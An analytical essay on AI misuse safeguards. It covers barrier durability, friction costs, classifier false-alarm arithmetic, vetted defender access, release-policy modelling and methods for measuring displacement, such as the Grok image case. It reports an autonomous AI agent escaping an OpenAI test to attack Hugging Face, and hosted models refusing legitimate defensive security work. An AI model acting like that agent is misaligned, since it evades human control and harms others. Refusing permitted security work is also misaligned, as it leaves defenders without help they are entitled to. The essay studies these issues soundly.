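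### Which barriers last

The evidence that barriers are temporary is strongest where the defender acted once and demand stayed high, as with the ephedrine suppliers and the booter takedowns. Other measures lasted longer because someone maintained them or because the alternative was worse.

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for Google advertisements that warned people searching for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while those on American targets grew faster than before. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the campaign ended, according to Collier and colleagues. They suggest that the advertisements kept newcomers out without changing the behaviour of existing customers. A market whose customers grow up or lose interest needs newcomers, so a warning can keep working on each new group.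 The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results, so the British campaign may have been unusually successful.

PayPal's closure of booters' accounts also had a lasting effect. The sellers switched to Bitcoin, but many of their customers didn't. At vDOS, only 11% of customers who had paid by PayPal switched. The booter probably stayed profitable until the police arrested its operators, but it lost most of those customers because paying in Bitcoin was too much trouble, even though the option was open to everyone.

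Airport metal detectors are a maintained measure, since staff screen passengers every day. Collier and colleagues cite a study of hijackings from 1931 to 2003, which found that the detectors and tougher enforcement significantly reduced hijackings. Enders and Sandler found that terrorists turned to other kinds of attack. But terrorists did not learn to carry guns through the detectors in large numbers. A barrier can remain hard to get past for decades even if displacement offsets part of its benefit.

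Developers of hosted models can maintain their safeguards, and this seems to work where they invest in it. The best evidence is the rise from ten minutes to seven hours, although it comes from only two systems. But developers have to keep renewing the safeguards for as long as people keep looking for bypasses.

Researchers have tried to make open-weight models forget harmful knowledge before release, but Bengio and colleagues report that a small amount of further training can restore it. Leaving harmful material out of the training data seems to last better, though it does little against scams or fake comments.

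Even well-maintained safeguards on hosted models prevent less misuse once people can turn to a comparable model with weaker ones. The UK AI Security Institute notes that the cost of developing a model with a given level of ability has fallen quickly, so more organisations can build one, and some will release it with weak safeguards or none. Strong safeguards still give time to prepare, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer".

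How useful that time is depends on what people do with it. In July 2026, ThreatDown predicted that models comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview would reach criminal markets within about six months. Sivesind (2026) relayed the forecast to security managers in *Age of AI Cybercrime Report Gives Orgs Six-Month Window to Act*. ThreatDown sells the monitoring it recommends, and the date is a guess. But if a company fixes the flaws in its software before such models arrive, it will keep the benefit of those fixes after the barrier is gone.

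## What friction costs legitimate users and defenders

A company can fix its software before attackers get stronger models only if the safeguards that slow the attackers don't also slow the people fixing it. Nearly every safeguard places some burden on honest users, who vastly outnumber misusers on a large AI service. A safeguard's selectivity is how much more it burdens a misuser than an honest user.

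A phone check is fairly selective because it burdens someone who needs many accounts more than someone who needs one. But even a selective safeguard can impose a large total burden on honest users. Suppose an ID check takes an honest user one minute and delays a misuser by ten hours, and one user in 10,000 is a misuser. The check then takes about 167 hours of honest users' time for each misuser it delays. That is worthwhile if the misuser was planning to attack a hospital, but not if they wanted to write fake restaurant reviews.

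### Postage for email

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), by the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, proposed an early barrier meant to slow spammers much more than ordinary users. A sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle for every message, and the recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly. With a ten-second puzzle, someone who sends ten emails a day would hardly notice the delay, but a spammer with one computer would need 116 days to send a million.

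In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be to contain spammers who solved the puzzles on other people's hacked computers. The two answers were similar. When they compared these answers with sending records from a large internet provider, they found that a significant number of legitimate senders could not have kept up their normal volume of email.

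Suppose the puzzle limits each computer to 1,000 messages a day. A club that emails a newsletter to 5,000 members from one computer needs five days to send it. A spammer with 10,000 hacked computers can still send 10 million messages a day, and the computers' owners pay for the electricity. The scheme relies on volume to distinguish spammers from everyone else, but some honest people also send in bulk.

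A rate limit on an AI model that is low enough to hinder someone who wants a thousand fake comments would also hinder a shop that wants a thousand product descriptions translated. For the puzzles they proposed for email, Dwork and Naor suggested a shortcut that would let approved bulk senders solve them with little computation, but somebody would have to decide whom to approve.

### When most alarms are false

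Monitoring looks more selective than postage because it singles out suspicious users instead of charging everyone, but its selectivity depends heavily on how rare misuse is. Suppose one in 10,000 of a service's million users is a misuser, and an automated classifier flags 90% of misusers and 1% of honest users. It would flag 90 misusers and about 10,000 honest users.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
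|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest users | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, or about one in 112. If *m* is the share of users who are misusers, *t* the share of misusers whom the classifier flags and *e* the share of honest users whom it flags by mistake, the share of correct flags is

*mt* / (*mt* + (1 − *m*)*e*)

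Catching every misuser would barely raise the share of correct flags, to one in 101. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the classifier flagged 0.1% of honest users, one flag in 12 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, it could flag only about one honest user in 11,000.

If the provider automatically banned everyone the classifier flagged, 111 honest people would lose their accounts for each misuser. The provider could reduce the harm from each mistake by instead asking for a phone code, lowering the account's daily limit or having a person look at the case. If that person recognised 90% of the flagged misusers and wrongly suspected 1% of the flagged honest users, the provider would ban 81 misusers and 100 honest users. This assumes that the classifier and the reviewer make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, since a novelist writing about a hacker may look suspicious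 to both. At ten minutes a case, the reviews would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person.

The same arithmetic applies to appeals against automatic bans. If honest users and misusers are equally likely to appeal, 99% of the appeals come from honest users, so a reviewer who rejects most appeals mainly rejects honest users.

Automatic bans make more sense where misuse is common. If half the accounts linked to a known scam network belong to misusers, the same classifier's flags on those accounts are correct about 99% of the time.

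### Security researchers and restricted models

In computer security, an honest request and a malicious one can be identical. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, explains in Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) that asking an AI to exploit a bug can be a key step in confirming that the bug is real and worth fixing. He compares such tools to a hammer, which is essential for building but can also be a weapon.

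When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked the model's answers in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and in most cases had the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). If the classifier misjudged an honest user, that user would therefore usually get a weaker answer rather than a refusal. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) adds that Anthropic released the same model under the name Mythos without some of the safeguards.

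Within days, the American government imposed much heavier friction by restricting exports of both models, according to Begeek, at least partly because of a report that users could get past their protections. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) describes an open letter against the restrictions, signed by more than 40 security leaders. They argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, and that other leading models had the same weakness. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who led the group, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July, but Mythos 5 came back only for vetted American organisations.

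Users continued to complain about the companies' own safeguards. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, described inconsistent answers and limits that changed almost daily, even in programmes meant to relax them. Thompson said this was driving serious researchers to downloadable models such as GLM. An anonymous researcher at a smartphone component maker said that outside Anthropic's vetted programme, the company's tools were almost useless once they detected security work.

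Some researchers would use local models even if providers loosened their refusals. Paolo Stagno, chief technology officer of Crowdfense, which buys software exploits, finds vetted programmes patronising. But Stagno's team also uses only local models to search for new flaws, so that nothing leaks to a provider or ends up in a future model's training data. These views come from a few people, several of whom make a living from offensive security, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

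The best-documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that the company was reconstructing the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, and that commercial models rejected requests containing real attack commands. Hugging Face then turned to GLM 5.2. The defenders faced stricter safeguards than the attacker, an autonomous AI agent that had escaped from an internal OpenAI test where it was running with reduced safeguards.

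Hugging Face has not said how much time it lost to the refusals or which providers' models refused. It recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready on one's own machines for work that hosted models refuse. Its co-founder Clement Delangue went further in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) and called for unrestricted models for all defenders, "not just a few selected ones". By 21 July, OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted customers, which helped with later defence but came too late for the first analysis.

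Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* is named for the friction that safeguards impose on legitimate security work. It advises security teams to record how often their models refuse. The advice is sound, although Cisco sells security products. Published records from many teams would reveal far more about selectivity than interviews can.

### Vetted access for defenders

Vetted access is meant to distinguish defenders from attackers who make the same requests, by checking who is asking. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to open its Claude Mythos models to organisations that secure critical software. A separate Cyber Verification Program gave approved security teams looser safeguards on less powerful models. In October the company merged the two into a single programme with three tiers, as *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes.

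| Tier | Permitted work | Who can join | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Security teams, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | A few days |
| Red Team | Also authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks | Organisations only | Up to a few weeks |
| Specialized | Also tests on systems such as power grids and flight software | A small group of authorised organisations | Jointly with the US government |

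Anthropic tested the tiers with ten simulated multistage cyber operations, which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted five times each. For an ordinary customer, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. For a customer with Defense access, they blocked 46 at some point and four succeeded. Since that tier isn't meant for running whole attacks, most of those blocks were probably intentional. The test therefore measures how well the safeguards stop attacks, but not how often they obstruct someone analysing malware or repairing a website.

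In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its public models "block most cyber work" and that it is still trying to reduce false alarms for people writing secure code. It says these users can still review code and patch known flaws. But in *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), the developer behind techtipsy describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product under development. Claude Code found one that could be fixed by changing a single line, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The developer could have applied for an exemption, but objected to waiting several business days, handing over an ID or passport and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval.

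A large company can spread the effort of applying for vetted access over a whole security team, while a lone developer may have to do it all for one small repair. Individuals can't join the Red Team tier. Vetting therefore gives the organisations it admits access that a blanket refusal would deny them, but it doesn't help honest people who don't qualify or don't think it's worth applying. It also doesn't restrict attackers who use open-weight models.

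Glasswing's partners have had substantial results. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that they found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software. By October, more than 33,000 of the flaws had been rated high or critical in severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some of them, and Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times as large.

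A flaw that has been found is still dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, even though finding flaws was easier than ever.

### A model of who gets delayed

Restricting a model can be useful even if attackers eventually get a comparable one, because defenders can prepare in the meantime. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* examines what happens if the restriction delays defenders too. It compares four policies for a developer: keeping control of the model, giving selected defenders a head start before releasing the weights, releasing the weights immediately with safeguards, or releasing them with hardly any.

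Under controlled access, people without access look for a substitute, such as a stolen copy or a rival's model. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate *λ*, so the chance that a member has one after *t* years is

1 − e^(−*λt*)

At the baseline rates, sophisticated attackers wait an average of about 12.6 months (0.95 a year) and defenders about 17 months (0.70 a year).

| Time since the developer restricted the model | Sophisticated attackers with a substitute | Defenders with a substitute |
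|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 38% | 30% |
| 1 year | 61% | 50% |
| 2 years | 85% | 75% |

Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring them, to illustrate a case in which attackers find substitutes faster, perhaps because they are willing to steal a model or buy access through a middleman. The published lag between hosted and open-weight models can't replace the assumed rates, because people don't all switch as soon as a model comes out.

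Restriction gives an advantage to whichever group finds substitutes sooner, which in the table is the attackers. After a year, 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a comparable model. Releasing the model at that point would help a larger share of defenders than of attackers, provided both groups can use it equally well.

To give defenders a head start, restriction must therefore delay attackers more than defenders. But Commey does not conclude that restriction should end whenever it fails this test. Opportunistic offenders hardly look for substitutes, so they gain almost the full benefit of a release. If there are many of them, or if a release could cause a severe and irreversible loss, restriction may still do more good than harm.

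A head start for selected defenders is useful only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate *μ*, attackers find substitutes at a rate *λ*ₛ and the head start lasts *τ* years, the chance of this is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*ₛ) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*ₛ)*τ*))

Commey's baseline for *μ* is 2.5 a year, so deployment takes about five months on average. A six-month head start then works 60% of the time and a one-year head start 70%. Even an unlimited head start would work only 72% of the time, because attackers sometimes act before deployment is complete, however long the developer waits. If deployment takes two years on average, a one-year head start works only 26% of the time. Faster repairs would therefore help Glasswing's partners more than a longer period of exclusive access.

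In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of English-speaking countries, as a sign that the agencies no longer think powerful hacking abilities can be limited to benign users.

### When removable safeguards are still worth having

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can strip all the safeguards from an open-weight model. The safeguards can still be worthwhile if they put off enough casual misusers without obstructing too much legitimate work. In the simpler version of the model, a release with safeguards is better than one without them when

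*δm* + *ρ*(*I*₀ − *I*₁) > *βfd* + (*b*₀ − *b*₁)

The left side is what the safeguards achieve and the right side is what they cost.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | Yearly harm from opportunistic misuse if there are no safeguards | 0.62 |
| *δ* | Share of that misuse which safeguards deter | 0.62 |
| *I*₀, *I*₁ | One-time irreversible loss from release, without and with safeguards | 0.52, 0.38 |
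| *ρ* | Discount rate, which turns a one-time loss into a yearly one | 0.35 |
| *d* | Defensive capability the model provides | 1.50 |
| *f* | Share of that capability lost to safeguards (not the added cost *f* of earlier sections) | 0.13 |
| *β* | Harm prevented by each unit of defensive capability | |
| *b*₀, *b*₁ | Other yearly benefits, without and with safeguards | 0.40, 0.34 |

The condition leaves out sophisticated attackers because they can do the same damage with either version. If *β* is 1, the left side is 0.43 and the right side is 0.26, so the safeguards are worth having. They would still be worth having if they deterred only about a third of opportunistic misuse. But if there were hardly any opportunistic misuse to deter, they would do more harm than good.

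The baseline values, like the two rates, are hypothetical. Commey also ran the fuller model on 2,048 combinations of values. Releasing the weights with safeguards was the best option in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and release with hardly any safeguards in 7%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 32% of combinations when Commey let the values vary more widely, and in 8% when they varied less.

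Under this model, the things a developer would need to know to choose a policy include how long each group takes to find a substitute, how quickly defenders turn access into protection, and how often safeguards block defenders' work. The model alone can't settle the choice, and there are no good measurements of any of these yet.

### Openness and control

Supporters of openness argue that restrictions mostly limit the people who obey them. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that defenders are at an "asymmetric disadvantage" if safeguards restrict them while attackers have capable models. Mark Dowd, another security researcher, objects to large private companies deciding alone which security work is acceptable.

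Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restriction without a supervised alternative pushes people towards tools that nobody can audit. For countries that can't train their own models, open weights may also be the only way to avoid depending on foreign companies. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This is good evidence that people ignore workplace bans, but weaker evidence that they escape supervision, since many public tools run on hosted models whose providers can monitor use.

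The case for control starts from the fact that a developer cannot take back a released model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that developers should therefore have to produce credible evidence that they can manage the risks before publishing the weights. It warns against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety.

Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) gives a different reason. Doctors know how to poison people and engineers know how to destroy bridges, but they very rarely do so, partly because their long training also teaches them professional ethics. AI can give the same ability to someone without any of that training. This strongly supports safeguards that stop novices, but gives little reason to refuse experienced security researchers, who belong to a profession with that kind of training.

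Both sides also have commercial interests. Commey points out that controlled access protects a company's subscription revenue whether or not it improves security. A company that releases its weights can gain users and weaken competitors while misuse harms other people. Anthropic sells access to restricted models, and Delangue's company hosts open ones.

The two sides are closer on policy than their rhetoric suggests. Gomes wants controls built into the chips that run open-weight models, and Özcan and colleagues want to allow open release where developers can show that it is safe. They disagree mainly about what to do until such controls or evidence exist. Events may also change people's minds. At the end of October 2026, after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, Lambert re-examined his own view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He saw the strain on emergency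 security teams as a sign that the system was working, but expected the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

For security work, whether a refusal is justified depends on the task. Hugging Face could analyse the attack against it with an open-weight model, and a determined attacker could use the same model for jobs of similar difficulty. Refusing such jobs on a hosted model slows defenders while hardly hindering that attacker. It may still stop opportunistic offenders who wouldn't bother to switch, so providers have some reason to be careful. Sending the request to a weaker model is a reasonable compromise if that model is no better at attacks than the open-weight ones and can still do the defender's job. Hosted models keep a clear lead on the hardest attacks, so refusing those requests denies attackers help they can't yet get elsewhere, and defenders have more reason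 to accept vetting.

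## How to measure whether a safeguard reduced misuse

A refusal may stop an attacker or only delay a defender, depending on what each of them does next. The harm depends on what people manage to do with any tool, but AI providers usually publish figures about events on their own service, such as refusal rates, blocked prompts and banned accounts. Those figures don't show what people did after a refusal.

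A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. If someone asks for a scam message ten times and gets it on the tenth, the refusal rate is 90% even though the safeguard didn't stop them. A rise in blocked prompts may mean that misuse is growing, that the classifier has become stricter or that it is making more mistakes. Ban counts are just as ambiguous, since one person who opens five accounts can add five bans to the total.

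Suppose a provider blocks 10,000 prompts from 2,000 people in a month. Of these people, 1,500 are honest users whose prompts the classifier flagged by mistake. Of the 500 misusers, 300 find a bypass, 150 switch to another model and 50 give up. The provider can truthfully report 10,000 blocked prompts, but the safeguard has stopped only 50 people from misusing AI.

Counts of blocked prompts lack a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the safeguard. ChatGPT's refusal to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi would have looked like a success if the same user had not come back with a progress report. Providers still need these counts to run their services, because a sudden drop in blocked prompts may be the first sign of a new bypass. But estimating how much harm a safeguard prevented requires a comparison with people or places it didn't affect.

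### The weighted displacement quotient

Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson proposed one such comparison for crime in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* (2003). Their weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) compares the change in offending around a measure with the change where the measure applied. Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, gives the formula:

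WDQ = (*B*₁/*C*₁ − *B*₀/*C*₀) / (*A*₁/*C*₁ − *A*₀/*C*₀)

Here *A* is the number of incidents in the treated area, *B* the number in the area where displaced offenders would probably go, and *C* the number in a control area that the measure doesn't affect. The subscript 0 means before the measure and 1 means after it. Dividing by *C* adjusts for changes that would have happened anyway.

Suppose a chatbot provider introduces a phone check. Scams traced to its service fall from 1,000 to 600, scams traced to a rival chatbot rise from 500 to 620, and a control group of scams that don't involve chatbots stays at 10,000. The top of the formula is the change in the rival's scams as a fraction of the control group, 0.062 − 0.050 = 0.012. The bottom is the same change for the provider, 0.060 − 0.100 = −0.040. The quotient is −0.3, so 30% of the reduction moved to the rival. The check reduced scams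 across the two services by 400 − 120 = 280.

| Quotient | Meaning, if misuse fell on the treated service |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Misuse fell even more in the refuge than on the treated service |
| Between 0 and 1 | Benefits spread to the refuge, but were smaller there |
| 0 | The refuge did not change |
| Between −1 and 0 | Displacement cancelled part of the gain |
| −1 | Displacement cancelled the whole gain |
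| Below −1 | The refuge gained more misuse than the treated service lost |

The condition in the heading matters because the quotient can also be positive when misuse rises on both services, which makes the top and bottom of the formula both positive. Without the condition, a careless reader could mistake a failed safeguard for one whose benefits had spread.

The result also depends heavily on the control. In the next table, the counts for the two chatbots stay the same and only the control changes.

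| Control after the check | Scams expected on treated service | Scams expected on rival | Prevented on treated service | Extra on rival | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 900 | 450 | 300 | 170 | −0.57 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 120 | −0.30 |
| 12,000 | 1,200 | 600 | 600 | 20 | −0.03 |

If scams in general were growing by 20%, the rival would have had 600 even without displacement, so the phone check caused almost none of its increase. An evaluator who picks a control that is growing for unrelated reasons can bring the estimate of displacement close to zero.

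Cahill stresses that the quotient is descriptive. It has no margin of error, so the evaluator has to judge separately whether the changes are larger than chance would produce. If incidents happen independently at a steady rate, the difference between two counts has a standard error of roughly the square root of their sum. For 500 and 620 that is 33, so a rise of 120 is very unlikely to be due to chance. With a tenth as many incidents, the rival's count would rise from 50 to 62 and the standard error would be 11. The quotient would still be −0.3, but the rise of 12 could easily be due to chance.

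It also gives every incident the same weight. If the 120 displaced scams took people's life savings and the 400 that disappeared were clumsy attempts to steal gift cards, the safeguard did harm even though it scored well.

### Finding the refuge

Choosing *B* is harder than the arithmetic. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* recommends a refuge that offenders have a plausible reason to choose, that is similar in size to the treated area, and that no other measure affects at the same time.

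A user blocked from a chatbot might, for example, turn to a second account, another hosted chatbot, a criminal reseller, an open-weight model or human labour. An evaluator who checks only one of these may miss most of the displacement, but combining them all into one broad category may also hide it. If the category is "all online scams" and contains 50,000 incidents, 120 more would be well within the normal variation.

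The last criterion is particularly hard to meet because AI providers often change their models and safeguards. If the rival tightens its own rules in the same month, its count may fall even while it receives displaced users. Sharing information after bans has a similar effect. The control must also be unaffected by the safeguard, which makes another popular chatbot a poor choice because blocked users might go there.

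Measuring several refuges helps because misuse may rise in one and fall in another. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives an example in which crime falls by 100 where police intervene, rises by 50 in one neighbouring area and falls by 25 in another, for a net reduction of 75. Likewise, one chatbot could gain displaced users while misuse falls on another because users are nervous. Cahill studied crime around public housing that two American cities were rebuilding, using two rings around each site, one extending to 1,000 feet and the other from there to 2,000 feet. In Washington, the results were similar across areas and periods and suggested a diffusion of benefits, but in Milwaukee they were mixed. A finding is more credible when several refuges agree, though misuse may still have moved somewhere nobody thought to check.

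Displacement is hardest to measure when misuse moves to a private computer running an open-weight model, because nobody can count what happens there. In the phone-check example, the measured net reduction was 280 scams. If 280 more scams had moved to private computers, the safeguard would have achieved nothing, but the quotient would still be −0.3. A quotient based only on services that keep records therefore tends to understate displacement. Harm from a private computer becomes visible only when it reaches a victim, a bank or a social media platform, so it has to be counted there.

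### Grok's image tool in January 2026

xAI owns both Grok and X, where Grok has a public account. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. X then restricted the tool in stages within about a week, while several independent groups were counting the images it produced. Few AI safeguards have come this close to a natural experiment, in which events outside researchers' control create a useful comparison.

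Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand and estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, randomly sampled 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It estimated that 65% of all the images from that period, or just over three million, were sexualised images of men, women or children, including about 23,000 of children.

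Other counts also differed. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of some 20,000 images, while TechSpot cited researcher Genevieve Oh's calculation that 85% of images were sexualised. The periods and definitions varied, so a before-and-after comparison has to use the same definition throughout. AI Forensics came closest to doing this when it repeated its measurement two weeks later and reported the results in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

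| Date | Event or measurement |
|---|---|
| 25 December to 1 January | 53% of sampled images show minimal attire |
| 31 December | Musk posts a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 8 or 9 January | X limits Grok's image generation on the network to paying users |
| 13 to 14 January | Fewer than 10% of images show minimal attire |
| 14 or 15 January | X announces a ban on images of real people in revealing clothing, for all users |
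| 19 to 20 January | Grok's separate app and website still produce sexualised images |

The sources differ by a day on the dates of both of X's announcements, probably because of time zones. Conger and colleagues date the paywall to 8 January, while Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) and AI Forensics date it to the 9th. Desmarais (2026), writing for Euronews, dates the wider restrictions to 14 January, while AI Forensics dates them to the 15th.

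The fall from 53% to below 10% is in the share of images, and none of these investigations published a count of sexualised images after the restrictions, but the available figures allow a rough estimate. At the peak, Grok posted about 490,000 images a day, including at least 200,000 sexualised images of women. If the total had stayed the same, a 10% share would have meant 49,000 a day, more than all the images Grok had been posting daily before the surge. But Conger and colleagues report that the paywall greatly reduced the total. Verified users had accounted for only 22% of images before it and for nearly all of them afterwards. If those users had continued at the same rate, the daily total would have dropped to about 108,000, and 10% of that is 11,000. The definitions don't match exactly, but on either assumption the number of public sexualised images fell by at least three-quarters.

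The measure that caused the fall is harder to identify. AI Forensics took its second sample just before or around when X announced the wider ban. X may have introduced filters before announcing them, as AI Forensics suspected, or paying users may have asked for different things. Pressure on users was also rising. Musk had threatened consequences for illegal images on 3 January, Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on the 12th, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok the same day. The surge had started with a joke by Musk, so some users would probably have got bored within a fortnight anyway. Without a control group, nobody can separate these effects.

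The nearest alternative for users restricted on X was Grok's own app and website. Bloomberg noted that the standalone app still made images without a subscription, and the later ban didn't cover the app or website. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and that it was far more explicit than the images on X. That doesn't prove displacement, because Wired and AI Forensics had reported such content on Grok's website on 7 January, before the paywall. A surge there after the restrictions would be evidence of displacement, but only xAI has the daily figures.

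None of these investigations measured movement to other companies' tools or open-weight image generators. The Grok case therefore gives a rough value for the change in *A*, but no value for *B* and no obvious *C*.

There is still reason to think that displacement was incomplete. Tools for digitally undressing people in photographs existed long before Grok began doing it in public, yet Conger and colleagues found nothing on a similar scale. At its peak in 2023, one of the largest forums for such material hosted 43,000 videos. Videos on one site aren't directly comparable with images on a social network, and nobody knows how many pictures people made in private. But if millions of users had been willing to look for a specialist tool, more of them would probably have done so before Grok offered the feature.

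Moving to a private tool also changes the harm. According to AI Forensics, 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok's account were replies to other people's posts, so the altered picture often appeared in front of the victim and the victim's followers. Someone who makes the same picture on a website has to share it before it can humiliate anyone. The displacement may be partly benign, though the more explicit images could do greater damage if they spread. A count would also miss a side effect of the paywall. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* objects that the paywall turned abuse into a paid feature, but points out that payment records could help trace offenders.

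X may have unintentionally created a better experiment. According to DW, X said it was blocking images of real people in underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". If the block did differ between countries, researchers could compare victims' reports in countries with and without it. Those countries also differ in their laws and police, so researchers would have to measure changes in reports against each country's own earlier trend.

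### Cybercrime before and after ChatGPT

When there is no untreated group, a long record of the same outcome can serve as a substitute. An interrupted time series estimates the trend before an event, extends it forward and compares it with what happened. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, applied this method to ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Their model is

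*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*t* + *β*₂*D* + *β*₃*s*

where *Y* is the number of reports in a week, *t* the time since the data began, *D* is 0 before the release and 1 after it, and *s* is the time since the release. *β*₂ measures any sudden jump, and *β*₃ any change in the rate of growth. A study of a new safeguard could use the same equation and look for a sudden drop.

They took their data from AbuseIPDB, where system administrators report internet addresses involved in attacks or spam, and Chainabuse, where people report cryptocurrency scams.

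| | Malicious internet addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to October 2023 | January 2021 to October 2023 |
| Weekly reports expected at ChatGPT's release | About 4.6 million | About 950 |
| Jump at release | 1.12 million (24%) | 722 (76%) |
| Change in weekly growth afterwards | −16,670, not significant | +10 |

Both jumps were statistically significant, and they remained so in a second model that accounted for correlation between successive weeks' counts and, for the scams, for the price of Bitcoin. In that model, the 95% interval for the jump in scam reports ran from 58 to 1,342 a week, and the faster growth was no longer significant.

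The timing of the increase in malicious internet addresses is a reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused it. An internet address identifies a connected machine, and ChatGPT didn't give criminals a million more machines. It might have helped them write software to take over other people's machines, but they would have needed time to learn how, so the number of malicious addresses should have grown gradually as use of the tool spread. Instead, the number jumped at once and then stayed roughly level, which looks more like a change in how people collected the reports, or a single large attack.

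The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release, leaving scammers with a large group of frightened customers to target. Adjusting for the price of Bitcoin can't remove that effect. Reports also increase when the website that collects them becomes better known or when more companies connect their security systems to it. The scam figures are also inconsistent, because the fitted model implies about 163,000 reports over the whole period, far fewer than the study's stated total of 281,115.

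Luu and Samuel urge caution about causation and note that a control series would strengthen their method, but they didn't include one. Attacks that gain nothing from a chatbot would have been a useful control. If those attacks also jumped in December 2022, ChatGPT was probably not the cause. Another check is to run the model with false release dates. If many ordinary weeks produce jumps of similar size, the jump at ChatGPT's release is weak evidence of an effect. The study of booters was partly protected against such mistakes because it could compare countries affected by a police action with countries that weren't.

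The ChatGPT study is therefore weak evidence that AI increased cybercrime. It provides no evidence about the effect of safeguards, because it examines the release of ChatGPT, which already had some safeguards.

### Prices as a gauge of friction

Sellers of illicit services publish their prices, which makes prices easier to observe than the crimes themselves. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what people charge for making abusive images. The forum member who sold fake nude pictures in 2023 charged $1 for one, $8 for ten and $75 for ninety. The price should rise if safeguards make such pictures harder to produce, and collapse if a mainstream tool starts making them for free.

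But a price can also fall because demand has fallen. In the first half of 2026, members of the same forums who sold programming work complained that prices were dropping and jobs were getting scarcer, probably because their customers could now get code from an AI model. Someone who looked only at the price might conclude that there were more programmers. The number of sales helps to distinguish a fall in demand from a rise in supply.

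| | Sales rise | Sales fall |
|---|---|---|
| Price rises | Demand has grown | The service has become harder to provide |
| Price falls | The service has become easier to provide | Demand has shrunk |

A safeguard that works should raise the prices sellers charge and reduce how much they sell. Sellers advertise their prices but seldom their sales, and those who publish sales figures have a reason to exaggerate them. Researchers could roughly estimate sales from the number of customer reviews or from payments to known cryptocurrency wallets.

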